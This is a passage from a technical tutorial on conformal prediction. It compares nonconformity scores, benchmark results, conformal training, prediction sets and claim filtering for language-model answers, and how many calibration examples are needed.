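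In the previous section's delivery example, the model predicted 32 minutes and the threshold for the absolute residual was 9.6. Suppose that σ(x) is 3 minutes for this delivery, the estimated quantiles are 28 and 40, and the thresholds are 2.1 for the scaled residual and 1.5 for CQR. A candidate time of 40 minutes has an absolute residual of |40 − 32| = 8, which is below 9.6, so it is in the prediction set for that score. Its scaled residual is 8/3 ≈ 2.67, which is above 2.1, so it is not in the scaled residual's set. Its CQR score is max(28 − 40, 40 − 40) = 0, which is below 1.5, so it is in the CQR set. The table gives the full intervals for this delivery and for a harder one with a prediction of 50 minutes, a σ(x) of 7 and quantiles of 42 and 68.

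| Score | Easy delivery | Hard delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 22.4 to 41.6 | 40.4 to 59.6 |
| Scaled residual | 25.7 to 38.3 | 35.3 to 64.7 |
| CQR | 26.5 to 41.5 | 40.5 to 69.5 |

The CQR interval for the easy delivery extends 5.5 minutes below the 32-minute prediction and 9.5 minutes above it, because long delays are more common than very early arrivals.

Romano and colleagues point out two weaknesses of the scaled residual. If the spread is constant, estimating σ(x) only adds noise, and the intervals tend to be wider than those from the absolute residual. More seriously, the model for σ(x) learns from errors on the training data, and a neural network that nearly memorises those data makes almost no errors there. Its training errors therefore do little to predict where it will go wrong on new inputs. A common remedy is to divide by σ(x) + γ for some constant γ, which prevents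 extremely small denominators but also makes the widths more alike.

CQR limits the total error rate but not the share of errors on each side. An analyst can limit both by calibrating the two ends separately, allowing 5% of labels below the interval and 5% above. This guarantee is stronger, but it lengthened the average interval by about 12% in the CQR paper's tests.

One can also choose the shape of the prediction set first and then find a score that produces it. The score max(f(x) − y, (y − f(x))/2) gives intervals that extend twice as far above the prediction as below it, since it is at most q exactly when y lies between f(x) − q and f(x) + 2q. If deliveries take about 20 minutes when a bridge is open and about 50 when it is closed, a single interval covering both would include many times that almost never occur. With one model for each case, the score min(|y − f₁(x)|, |y − f₂(x)|) gives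 two short intervals when q is small. More generally, the *high-density score* is the negative of the estimated probability density of y at x, so the set contains every value whose estimated density is high enough.

### Scores for class probabilities

Three common scores start from p(y), the classifier's estimated probability for label y. The simplest is

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y),

which keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. Many papers call this method LAC, for "least ambiguous classifier".

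The cumulative-probability score comes from Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, and the method that uses it has the name *adaptive prediction sets* (APS). It adds up the probabilities of all the labels more probable than y, then adds a random fraction u of p(y):

s(x, y) = (total probability of the labels more probable than y) + u·p(y).

The set takes in labels from the most probable downwards until the running total passes the threshold.

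Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, add a penalty for labels far down the list. Their *regularized adaptive prediction sets* (RAPS) use

s(x, y) = APS score + λ·max(rank of y − k, 0),

where the most probable label has rank 1. Each rank beyond k costs an extra λ.

Suppose a classifier assigns an image the probabilities 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The table uses λ = 0.1, k = 1 and, for simplicity, u = 1.

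| Label | Probability | 1 − p | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| fox | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

If calibration gives thresholds of 0.80 for 1 − p, 0.96 for APS and 0.95 for RAPS, then 1 − p and RAPS both return {cat, dog}, while APS returns {cat, dog, fox}. All three scores rank the labels from most to least probable and differ only in where they cut off the list, which depends on the image. For a harder image with probabilities 0.46, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.17, the same thresholds give one label with 1 − p, three with APS and two with RAPS. If those probabilities are correct, the single label from 1 − p is right only 46% of the time.

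Romano and colleagues designed the APS score to be comparable between inputs. The labels can be laid end to end on a line from 0 to 1, most probable first, each taking up a length equal to its probability. A label's score is a random point within its segment, set by u. If the probabilities are correct, each segment belongs to the true label with a probability equal to its length, so the true label's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, for easy and hard inputs alike. A threshold of 0.9 therefore misses 10% of the true labels for both. By contrast, even with correct probabilities, the score 1 − p is nearly always close to 0 for easy inputs and often close to 1 for hard ones.

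The penalty in RAPS addresses a problem that arises with hundreds of labels. A classifier's estimates for very unlikely labels are mostly noise, so their order is largely random. If the true label ranks far down among these labels for even a few per cent of the calibration examples, APS needs a high threshold, and many prediction sets then include a large number of unlikely labels.

### Small sets or even coverage

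If the estimated probabilities are correct, the score 1 − p gives the smallest average set for a given overall coverage. Suppose half of all images are easy, with label probabilities 0.96, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, and half are hard, with 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Adding a label to the sets for one kind of image raises the average size by half a label and coverage by half of that label's probability. To reach 80% coverage with the fewest labels on average, we therefore add the most probable labels first, from either kind of image: 0.96, then 0.40, then 0.30. Easy images then get one label and hard images two, for an average of 1.5 labels and a coverage of 83%. The score 1 − p gives these same sets when the cut-off is at a probability of 0.30.

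But coverage is 96% for the easy images and 70% for the hard ones. Reaching at least 80% for both requires a third label for the hard images, which raises the average set size to 2. The cumulative-probability score is designed for this second solution, because it adds labels to each image's set until their total probability is high enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove in their textbook that, under some technical conditions, each score approaches its own optimum as the estimated probabilities approach the true ones.

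For numerical labels, the high-density score is the counterpart of 1 − p and gives the shortest sets on average. If the quantile estimates approach the true quantiles, CQR intervals approach the shortest intervals for which, at every x, the label is equally likely to fall above or below the interval.

Equal coverage for every input is not always desirable. In the example, exactly 80% coverage for the easy images would mean returning an empty set for one in six of them, although the classifier assigns one label a probability of 96%. With a perfect classifier, a method with exactly 90% coverage for every input would return the correct label 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this case in the RAPS paper to argue that equal coverage for every input is the wrong goal when the best possible model is highly accurate. They suggest instead requiring at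 least 90% coverage among sets of each size. Their argument is convincing for images with an unmistakable subject, but it is weaker in medicine and other fields where the features often leave the label uncertain.

### Three scores for the irises

Shafer and Vovk tried two other scores in the iris example besides the nearest-neighbour score described earlier. One measures how far a plant's sepal length is from the average for its species. The other works like a support vector machine. It finds the band of sepal lengths that separates the two species with the fewest mistakes, then gives a plant a score of 0 if it falls on its species' side of the band, 1 if it falls inside the band and infinity if it falls on the wrong side.

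To compare them, Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 plants from Anderson's 100. In each sample, they predicted the species of the last plant from the other 24 at the 92% confidence level.

| Result | Nearest neighbour | Species average | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, correct | 164 | 441 | 195 |
| One label, wrong | 32 | 33 | 42 |
| Both labels | 795 | 477 | 762 |
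| Empty set | 9 | 49 | 1 |
| Sets containing the true label | 959 | 918 | 957 |

The species-average score gave more than twice as many correct single-label sets as either of the other scores. It was also the only one with coverage close to 92%. The other two take few distinct values, so ties raise their coverage to about 96%. The nearest-neighbour score also uses only plants with similar sepals and does not account for versicolor sepals usually being longer.

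All three scores gave a wrong single label in 3% or 4% of the samples. Unlike an empty set, such an error can mislead a user. Single-label sets were correct 93% of the time with the species average, compared with 84% and 82% for the other two scores.

The score that performs best on average can still do badly on a particular plant. For the versicolor with a sepal length of 6.8, the score based on the species average gives p-values of 0.04 for setosa and 0.08 for versicolor, so the 92% prediction set is empty. The sepal is unusually long even for a versicolor, so the plant gets a high nonconformity score for both species, even though a long sepal is good evidence that it is not a setosa.

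### Benchmarks for regression and image classification

Romano and colleagues compared the three regression scores on eleven datasets, including medical spending, bike rentals and concrete strength. They randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 80% of the examples for training and calibration and 20% for testing. Every conformal method's average coverage was within half a percentage point of the 90% target. The table gives the average interval length as a multiple of the average absolute label.

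| Model | Absolute residual | Scaled residual | CQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 3.06 | 2.94 | not tested |
| Random forest | 2.24 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Neural network | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

Scaling the residual shortened the intervals by 16% to 19% for the forests and networks, and CQR shortened them by roughly another 23%. CQR beat both other scores on ten of the eleven datasets. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers adjusted the forests' quantile levels by cross-validation but fixed γ at 1 for the scaled residual.

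Without calibration, the same quantile networks covered only 88.5% of the labels, and their intervals were slightly longer, averaging 1.49. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested CQR against another way of combining quantile regression with conformal prediction and found that CQR usually gave shorter intervals.

For classification, the RAPS paper tested nine ready-made neural networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. In each of 100 trials, the researchers calibrated on 20,000 images and tested on another 20,000. They also included a simple method that gives every image a set of nearly the same size, containing its two or three most probable labels, for example. These are the average set sizes at 90% coverage for three of the networks:

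| Network | 1 − p | RAPS | Fixed size | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 1.65 | 2.01 | 2.42 | 19.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.76 | 2.09 | 2.64 | 10.4 |
| Inception | 4.06 | 5.24 | 6.27 | 88.8 |

As the theory predicts, 1 − p gave the smallest sets. APS gave far larger sets than the fixed-size method, even though the fixed-size method ignores how certain the network is. The penalty in RAPS removed most of the extra labels. With a heavy enough penalty, RAPS sets provably never contain more labels than the smallest fixed size that reaches the target coverage on the calibration set.

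The small sets of 1 − p have a cost, which appears when the images are grouped by the rank of the true label among the network's guesses. These are the results for ResNet-152:

| Rank of the true label | Images | Coverage with 1 − p | Average size | Coverage with APS | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,668 | 100% | 1.5 | 95% | 5.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,578 | 81% | 2.6 | 78% | 15.7 |
| 4 to 6 | 717 | 23% | 3.0 | 68% | 31.7 |
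| 7 to 10 | 334 | 0% | 2.9 | 63% | 41.0 |
| 11 to 100 | 622 | 0% | 2.7 | 55% | 57.8 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 81 | 0% | 2.4 | 23% | 96.7 |

This grouping favours large sets, since a set of three labels cannot contain the model's seventh guess. It also uses the true label, which is unknown at prediction time. A fairer comparison groups the images by the size of their sets, which the user can see. For ResNet-152, the largest gap between a group's coverage and the 90% target was 16 percentage points with 1 − p, 7 with APS and 4 with a version of RAPS tuned for this purpose.

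That version of RAPS used different settings from the one that averaged 2.09 labels. With k = 5 and a light penalty of λ = 0.001, coverage was between 88% and 93% for every group of set sizes, but the average set held about 7 labels. With λ = 0.1, the average fell to about 3, and coverage dropped to 71% in the small group of sets with 7 to 10 labels. A single score can therefore give small sets or fairly even coverage, depending on its settings, but it did not give both on these data.

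### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Work on newer models shows the same trade-off. *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) uses 15 image datasets to study models that match images to written descriptions of the labels. It reports that APS covers subgroups of the data better than 1 − p but gives large sets. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describes APS sets as much larger than those of 1 − p.

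Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, compared a wider range of scores using four networks and three image collections. To avoid depending on one error level, Boman averaged the set size over all levels from 0.1% up to the network's own error rate. The averages therefore include very high confidence levels, at which every method gives large sets, and are not comparable with the ImageNet sizes above. Smaller is better:

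| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT-B16 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the label | 8.46 | 8.93 | 5.57 |
| Margin | 8.12 | 9.54 | 5.35 |
| Distance to the class average | 8.53 | 6.88 | 2.78 |
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 8.39 | 4.25 |
| SAPS | 9.60 | 11.1 | 4.75 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 11.4 | 4.92 |
| APS | 15.5 | 25.8 | 6.71 |

The *margin* is the gap between the candidate label and the most probable other label. In its simplest form, it is the other label's probability minus the candidate's. The *fast gradient* score estimates how much the network's internal features would have to change for the network to give the candidate a probability of 1. *SAPS* is a variant of RAPS that uses only the highest probability, p₁, and the labels' ranks. The most probable label scores u·p₁, and every other label scores p₁ + λ(rank − 2 + u).

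The distance to the class average is the species-average score from the iris example, applied to a network's outputs or internal features. It gave the smallest prediction sets in every comparison except those with the two ResNets on ImageNet. Boman concludes that no score is best in every case and that the type of network may matter more than its accuracy.

For the class-average result, Boman compares each calibration example with the average of the *other* calibration examples in its class, but compares a new example with the average of all of them. The jackknife lacks a coverage guarantee because of this same asymmetry. With about 40 calibration images per ImageNet class, the effect on coverage is probably small, and calculating the averages from the training data would remove it.

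How a score measures distance can matter more than the choice between scores. The label distances in the table compare the whole list of probabilities with a list that has a 1 for the candidate label and 0 elsewhere. They use the cosine distance, which here equals

1 − p(y) / √(sum of the squares of all the probabilities).

With straight-line distance, the average for ResNet-50 on ImageNet rises from 8.46 to 137.7. This is probably because straight-line distance gives all 1,000 labels similar, moderate scores when the network is very unsure about an image, but gives a much higher score to a label that the network confidently and wrongly rejects. At very high confidence levels, the threshold must be high enough to include some of these rejected labels, so it also includes every label for the unsure images. Boman did not test 1 − p, which is not equivalent to either distance.

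Boman also found that APS gives smaller prediction sets when its random number u is replaced with a constant. Setting u to 0.001 reduced the average from 20.9 to 15.5 labels on ImageNet and from 18.2 to 6.7 on CIFAR-100, because the most probable label then always scores close to 0. Coverage is still guaranteed, since any constant gives a valid score. But with a constant u, APS scores lose the property that made them comparable between inputs. Boman measured only set size, so the results don't show how much less even coverage became across inputs.

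RAPS settings also differ between studies. Boman used λ = 0.2 and k = 1 throughout, while *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) uses λ = 0.01 and k = 5. On ResNet-152 at 90% coverage, the RAPS paper found that these settings gave average set sizes of 2.1 and 3.9 labels, respectively. A ranking that includes RAPS therefore applies only to the settings tested.

### Training a model to give small sets

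An analyst can also choose the model to make its prediction sets smaller, most simply by tuning a few settings. Romano and colleagues recommend choosing a quantile network's settings, such as its learning rate, to minimise the average interval length in cross-validation. For RAPS on ResNet-152, raising λ from 0 to 0.2 with k = 1 reduced the average set from 11.2 labels to 2.1 without retraining. The tuning examples should be separate from the calibration set, as a later section explains.

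A more ambitious approach is to make set size part of the training objective. Classifiers normally learn by maximising the probability of the true label, which is related to set size but not the same thing. Raising that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 improves the usual objective, even if the set already contained only the true label. In 2021 David Stutz and colleagues proposed *conformal training*, which imitates the whole conformal procedure during each training step:

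1. Divide a small batch of training examples in half.
2. Calculate a threshold from the scores of the first half.
3. Form prediction sets for the second half and measure their average size.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce that size.

The last step needs a size that changes smoothly with the weights, whereas a real set gains or loses whole labels. The method therefore replaces "in" or "out" with a number between 0 and 1,

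1 / (1 + exp((s − q)/T)),

where a small T makes the change from 1 to 0 more abrupt. For the first image above, with the score 1 − p, a threshold of 0.80 and T = 0.05, the four labels count as 0.999, 0.731, 0.269 and 0.047. They add up to 2.05, close to the real size of 2. A small change in the score of the dog or the fox alters this total about 200 times as much as the same change for the cat. Training therefore concentrates on labels near the threshold, where a small improvement can remove a label from the set. The calculation of q must be smooth as well, because otherwise the network could appear to improve by raising all its scores together.

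After training, the analyst discards these temporary thresholds and calibrates as usual on fresh examples, which keeps the coverage guarantee. On several image datasets, Stutz and colleagues obtained smaller sets on average than with ordinary training. The objective can also give some labels more weight than others, for example to discourage sets that mix harmless and dangerous diagnoses.

Training a network for small sets helps only to the extent that its probabilities are wrong, because with correct probabilities the score 1 − p already gives the smallest possible average sets. Real networks have limited data and capacity, and conformal training directs more of both toward the distinctions that affect the sets. An objective based only on average size also encourages low coverage on the hardest inputs, where each extra label adds little coverage.

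## Free-text answers, where the candidates cannot be listed

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so a program can score every label and compare each score with the threshold. A language model can answer a question with almost any text, so the possible answers cannot all be listed. Several answers may also be correct, such as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", while changing one word can make a correct answer wrong.

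Free-text answers cause problems in both steps of split conformal prediction. Calibration needs the score of the true label, but a question with many correct wordings has no single true label. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that a score based on probability would have to account for every valid wording, which is infeasible. Prediction needs a score for every candidate text, and these cannot be listed. Researchers have therefore changed the method to return either a set of sampled answers that probably includes an acceptable one, or a single answer with its doubtful claims removed.

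### Multiple-choice questions

The ordinary procedure works if a question comes with a list of options, even when the model's probabilities are hidden. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) asks the model the same question many times and bases the score on how often it picks each option. Suppose it picks B 13 times out of 20, C five times, A twice and D never. If the score is one minus the frequency, a threshold of 0.80 gives the set {B, C}.

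If the threshold is 1, option D can enter the set even though the model never picked it. With an open question, a program can't add a correct answer that the model never wrote. Open answers are also harder to check. According to *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), a multiple-choice answer is correct if it matches the right option exactly, whereas an open answer needs a judgement about its meaning.

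### Sampling until the set probably holds an acceptable answer

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sample answers one at a time and calibrate the rule for stopping. They need a *judge*, a person or program that decides whether an answer is acceptable for a given prompt. The judge is necessary only during calibration. For a new prompt, the procedure is:

1. Sample an answer from the model.
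2. Discard it if its quality score is below λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above λ₁. Otherwise add it to the set.
3. Stop if the confidence score of the whole set is at least λ₃, or after 20 samples. Otherwise return to step 1.

The quality score is the probability the model gives to the text, adjusted for length. Higher is better, unlike with a nonconformity score. The similarity score measures how many words two texts share in the same order. To measure confidence in the set, Quach and colleagues try the number of samples, the highest quality score and the sum of the quality scores.

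If each sample were independently acceptable with probability 0.3, seven samples would include an acceptable one with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. Real success rates are unknown and vary between prompts, so the thresholds have to come from calibration. With three thresholds, we can't simply read off a quantile of one list of scores. Quach and colleagues instead use a 2021 method called *Learn Then Test*:

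1. On part of the calibration data, find promising combinations of the three thresholds and order them from most to least likely to pass.
2. On the remaining n prompts, run the first combination and count the prompts whose sets contain no acceptable answer.
3. Calculate the probability of seeing that few misses, or fewer, if the true miss rate were α. The combination passes if this p-value is below δ, a second error level.
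4. Test the next combination, and stop at the first one that fails.
5. Among those that passed, choose the one with the best balance of small sets and few unnecessary samples.

With n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination can miss at most 4 prompts. If the true miss rate were 10%, 4 or fewer misses would occur with probability 2.4%, but 5 or fewer with probability 5.8%. An ordinary conformal threshold would allow 9 misses among the same 100 prompts. The stricter rule gives a different guarantee:

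P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is the coverage on new prompts once the thresholds are fixed. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of calibration sets lead to thresholds whose coverage is below 1 − α. The proof assumes i.i.d. prompts, so it does not apply to successive turns of one conversation.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, using models that are now very old, such as LLaMA-13B. The average miss rate over 100 trials never exceeded the chosen α. On the trivia questions, stopping rules based on quality scores gave sets less than half the size of those from a fixed number of samples, averaged over the achievable error levels.

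In one X-ray example, the first two sampled reports mentioned conditions that were not in the radiologist's report, and both had very low quality scores. The third scored 0.00536, which raised the sum above the stopping threshold of 0.00028, and the judge accepted it. For another patient, the program stopped after five reports, none of them acceptable. The guarantee allows such failures, because the demonstration used an α of 0.7, which guarantees only 30% coverage.

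### The judge and the sampler

The guarantee applies to whatever the judge accepts. For the X-rays, the judge was a program that compared 14 medical labels in the sampled report with those in the radiologist's. The labels don't record the side, so the program accepted the report in the example even though it placed scarring in the right lung instead of the left. A judge that is too strict is safer, because Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if the judge used for calibration never accepts an answer that the true standard would reject. Requiring an exact match with a correct reference answer meets this condition, but it makes the sets larger than necessary.

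The sampler can also fail to produce an acceptable answer. If 8% of questions have no acceptable answer among their 20 samples, no stopping rule can reach 95% coverage. Quach and colleagues' method then finds no valid thresholds and returns no set. According to *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), several other methods assumed that sampling would produce a correct answer. That paper instead estimates the lowest achievable error level for a given number of samples.

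*MiRD* (2026) divides the risk of a miss into two parts: the chance that no acceptable answer appears among the samples, and the chance that filtering removes every acceptable answer when there is one. In the example, the first part takes 8 of the 10 percentage points allowed at 90% coverage, so filtering may fail on only 0.02/0.92, or about 2.2%, of the remaining 92% of questions. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee, covering only questions where the reference answer is among the samples. In the example, 90% coverage of those questions would mean about 83% coverage over all questions.

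### Removing the least certain claims

A set of long answers is awkward to use because the reader still has to find the good one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead delete claims from a single answer until the remaining claims are probably all correct.

They connect this with prediction sets through *entailment*, the relation between a statement and whatever follows from it. The answer "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for the set of all statements that entail it, including "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky". The answer is correct exactly when this set covers the true, detailed statement. Deleting claims makes an answer less specific and enlarges its set, which the program never has to list.

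Calibration works as follows:

1. Let the model answer n questions, and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, with higher scores for claims more likely to be true.
3. Have a judge mark each claim as correct or false.
4. For each answer i, record V_i, the highest score of any false claim. If there are none, V_i is −∞.
5. Take the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest V_i as the threshold q.

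For a new question, the program keeps only the claims that score above q. No judge is necessary at this point. If the questions and their reference answers are exchangeable,

P(every claim kept is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is the same as for split conformal prediction, with V as the nonconformity score of a whole answer. If the new answer's V is at most q, all its false claims score at most q, so the program removes them.

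Suppose we calibrate on 19 answers. Five contain no false claim, and the V_i of the other 14 are 0.08, 0.15, 0.21, 0.26, 0.32, 0.37, 0.41, 0.48, 0.52, 0.57, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.93. The threshold is the 16th smallest value for 80% confidence, the 18th for 90% and the 19th for 95%. A new answer about Marie Curie makes five claims:

| Claim | Score | Correct? | Kept at 80% (q = 0.63) | Kept at 90% (q = 0.78) | Kept at 95% (q = 0.93) |
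|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was a physicist and chemist | 0.96 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| She came from Warsaw | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.81 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| She discovered radium in 1889 | 0.69 | no | yes | no | no |
| She studied in Paris | 0.55 | yes | no | no | no |

The discovery was in 1898, so the answer at 80% contains a false claim and counts as a miss. At 90% the false claim is gone, along with the true claim about Paris, which has an even lower score. At 95% only one claim remains. Above 95% the threshold is infinite, so the answer is empty. An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim.

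The score therefore determines how much useful text remains. Mohri and Hashimoto's best practical score came from asking GPT-4 for five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported the claim. They checked the claims by hand for 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, with about half the claims removed. For search questions, it rose by about 15 percentage points from over 75%, with a quarter of the claims removed. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing about a tenth of the claims.

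### Weaknesses of removing claims

The remaining claims must then be combined into a readable answer. Mohri and Hashimoto use GPT-4 for this, and the guarantee covers the combined text only if GPT-4 neither adds nor removes a claim. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that rewriting can introduce new false claims, and that filtering often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. Users can check the rewriting if they also see the list of retained claims, but the list doesn't restore the information that filtering removed.

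Claims that depend on each other cause another problem. In a mathematical argument, a correct step may make no sense after the program removes an earlier one. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a remedy called *coherent factuality*, which records the dependencies between steps and requires the retained steps to support each other. The paper also points out that a reliable record of these dependencies may not be available.

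A user might also accept an occasional false claim in a long answer. *IntroConformal* (2026), which covers image descriptions, limits the expected share of false claims among those kept. An answer with one false claim in ten then counts as an error of 0.1, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto's rule counts the whole answer as a miss. At the same α, this weaker guarantee keeps more text, but a 10% limit no longer means that 90% of answers are free of errors.

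### How much survives with recent models

Rehman and Yeh tested claim removal with GPT-6 Luna in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026). The model searched Wikipedia up to three times before answering, and the score measured how closely each claim matched the retrieved passages. They used 60 questions from each of three collections and repeatedly split each set of 60 into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing.

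| Questions | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | no filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | no filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | no filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
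| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

On TriviaQA, where 85% of answers needed no correction, the 90% target still removed 30% of the claims. This is probably partly due to the score. A false claim about the right subject can resemble a passage almost as closely as a true one, so a threshold high enough to remove the false claims also removes many true ones. The small calibration sets also contribute, because with 30 questions the 95% threshold is the largest V_i, which corresponds to a level of 30/31, or about 97%.

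GPT-6 Luna also judged its own claims, so "supported" means that the same model found support for them. With only 60 questions per collection, the percentages are rough estimates.

Earlier in 2026, Rehman and Yeh ran a similar experiment with two older models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Between 20% and 60% of claims remained at the 90% target, and between 4% and 31% at 95%. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions at the 95% target, 96% of answers counted as successes, but only 10% contained any text. Of the answers with text, 72% had support for every claim. This is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to all answers together, with empty ones counted as successes, and not to the non-empty answers separately.

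Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, also found many empty answers at high targets. They recommend checking whether the filtered text still contains enough information to answer the question. In their tests, larger language models did not consistently score claims better. A small model trained to recognise entailment did at least as well on biographies and needed far less computation.

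Both constructions also need calibration questions and answers that resemble those in use. When Chen and colleagues calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered answers from another model, the share of fully correct answers sometimes fell below the target, most clearly in mathematics. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding enough such false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty.

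## How many calibration examples are needed and how to check coverage

Marginal coverage averages over all the calibration sets that a user might have drawn. A hospital that calibrates a model once and then uses it for every patient has only one such set. With that set, the actual coverage may be 86% or 94% when the nominal level is 90%. More calibration examples make large deviations rarer, and for split conformal prediction we can calculate the probability of a deviation of a given size.

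### How coverage varies between calibration sets

Suppose the model is fixed, the examples are i.i.d. and no two scores are equal. Let F(t) be the probability that a new example, with its true label, scores at most t. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. Given the calibration set, coverage is therefore

C = F(the k-th smallest of S_1, …, S_n).

F turns each score into its position in the whole population, so a score that exceeds 30% of all scores becomes 0.3. This makes F(S_1), …, F(S_n) independent random numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. Since F preserves their order, C is the k-th smallest of n such numbers. Its distribution is a standard one, the *Beta distribution*:

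C ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with mean k/(n+1) and variance k(n+1−k) / ((n+1)²(n+2)).

The mean of this distribution is the marginal coverage derived earlier. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee controls only this mean, while the lower tail gives the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives too little coverage.

For example, take n = 100 and α = 0.1, so that k = 91. The 91st smallest of 100 random numbers is below 0.85 exactly when at least 91 of them are. Each is below 0.85 with probability 0.85, so the chance that coverage is below 85% is

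P(Binomial(100, 0.85) ≥ 91) ≈ 5.5%,

where Binomial(100, 0.85) is the number of successes in 100 independent trials that each succeed with probability 0.85. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table, all for α = 0.1:

| Calibration examples | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% | 74.1% |
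| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% | 82.6% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% | 84.8% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% | 86.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.95 points | about one in a million | 88.4% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, since coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates the smallest number that keeps coverage within a chosen distance of the target. For a target of 90%, the numbers are:

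| Largest deviation allowed | For 90% of calibration sets | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 90 | 128 | 227 |
| 1 point | 2,429 | 3,448 | 5,958 |
| 0.5 points | 9,733 | 13,821 | 23,875 |

Halving the deviation takes about four times as many examples. A 95% target needs about half as many for the smaller deviations, such as 1,270 instead of 2,429. These numbers don't depend on the model or the data, so a user can look them up before collecting calibration examples.

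### A guarantee for a single calibration set

A user who can't accept a 45% chance of coverage below 90%, which is what the ordinary threshold gives with 100 examples, can ask for the same kind of guarantee that the method for sampling free-text answers gave in the previous section:

P(C ≥ 1−α) ≥ 1−δ.

The outer probability refers to the draw of the calibration set.

To obtain it, we raise the threshold. Instead of the usual k, we take the smallest k for which

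P(Binomial(n, 1−α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

With n = 100, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 96th smallest score instead of the 91st. Only 4 of the 100 calibration examples lie above it, the same limit that Learn Then Test set in the previous section. Average coverage rises to about 95%. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, the intervals widen by about 20%. With 1,000 examples, the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 916th, and the intervals widen by about 5%.

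If even the largest calibration score is too low a threshold, the prediction set has to contain every label. To avoid this, n must satisfy (1−α)^n ≤ δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 29 examples, compared with 9 for the ordinary guarantee.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves the binomial condition and shows how it follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions. Ties can only raise coverage, so the guarantee still holds when scores are tied. A simpler but much cruder recipe, also from Vovk, is to run the ordinary method at the error level α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 1,000 examples it selects the 940th score instead of the 916th, and with 100 examples the error level becomes negative. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) builds on the bound behind this recipe to study coverage for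 individual inputs.

### Why exchangeability is not enough

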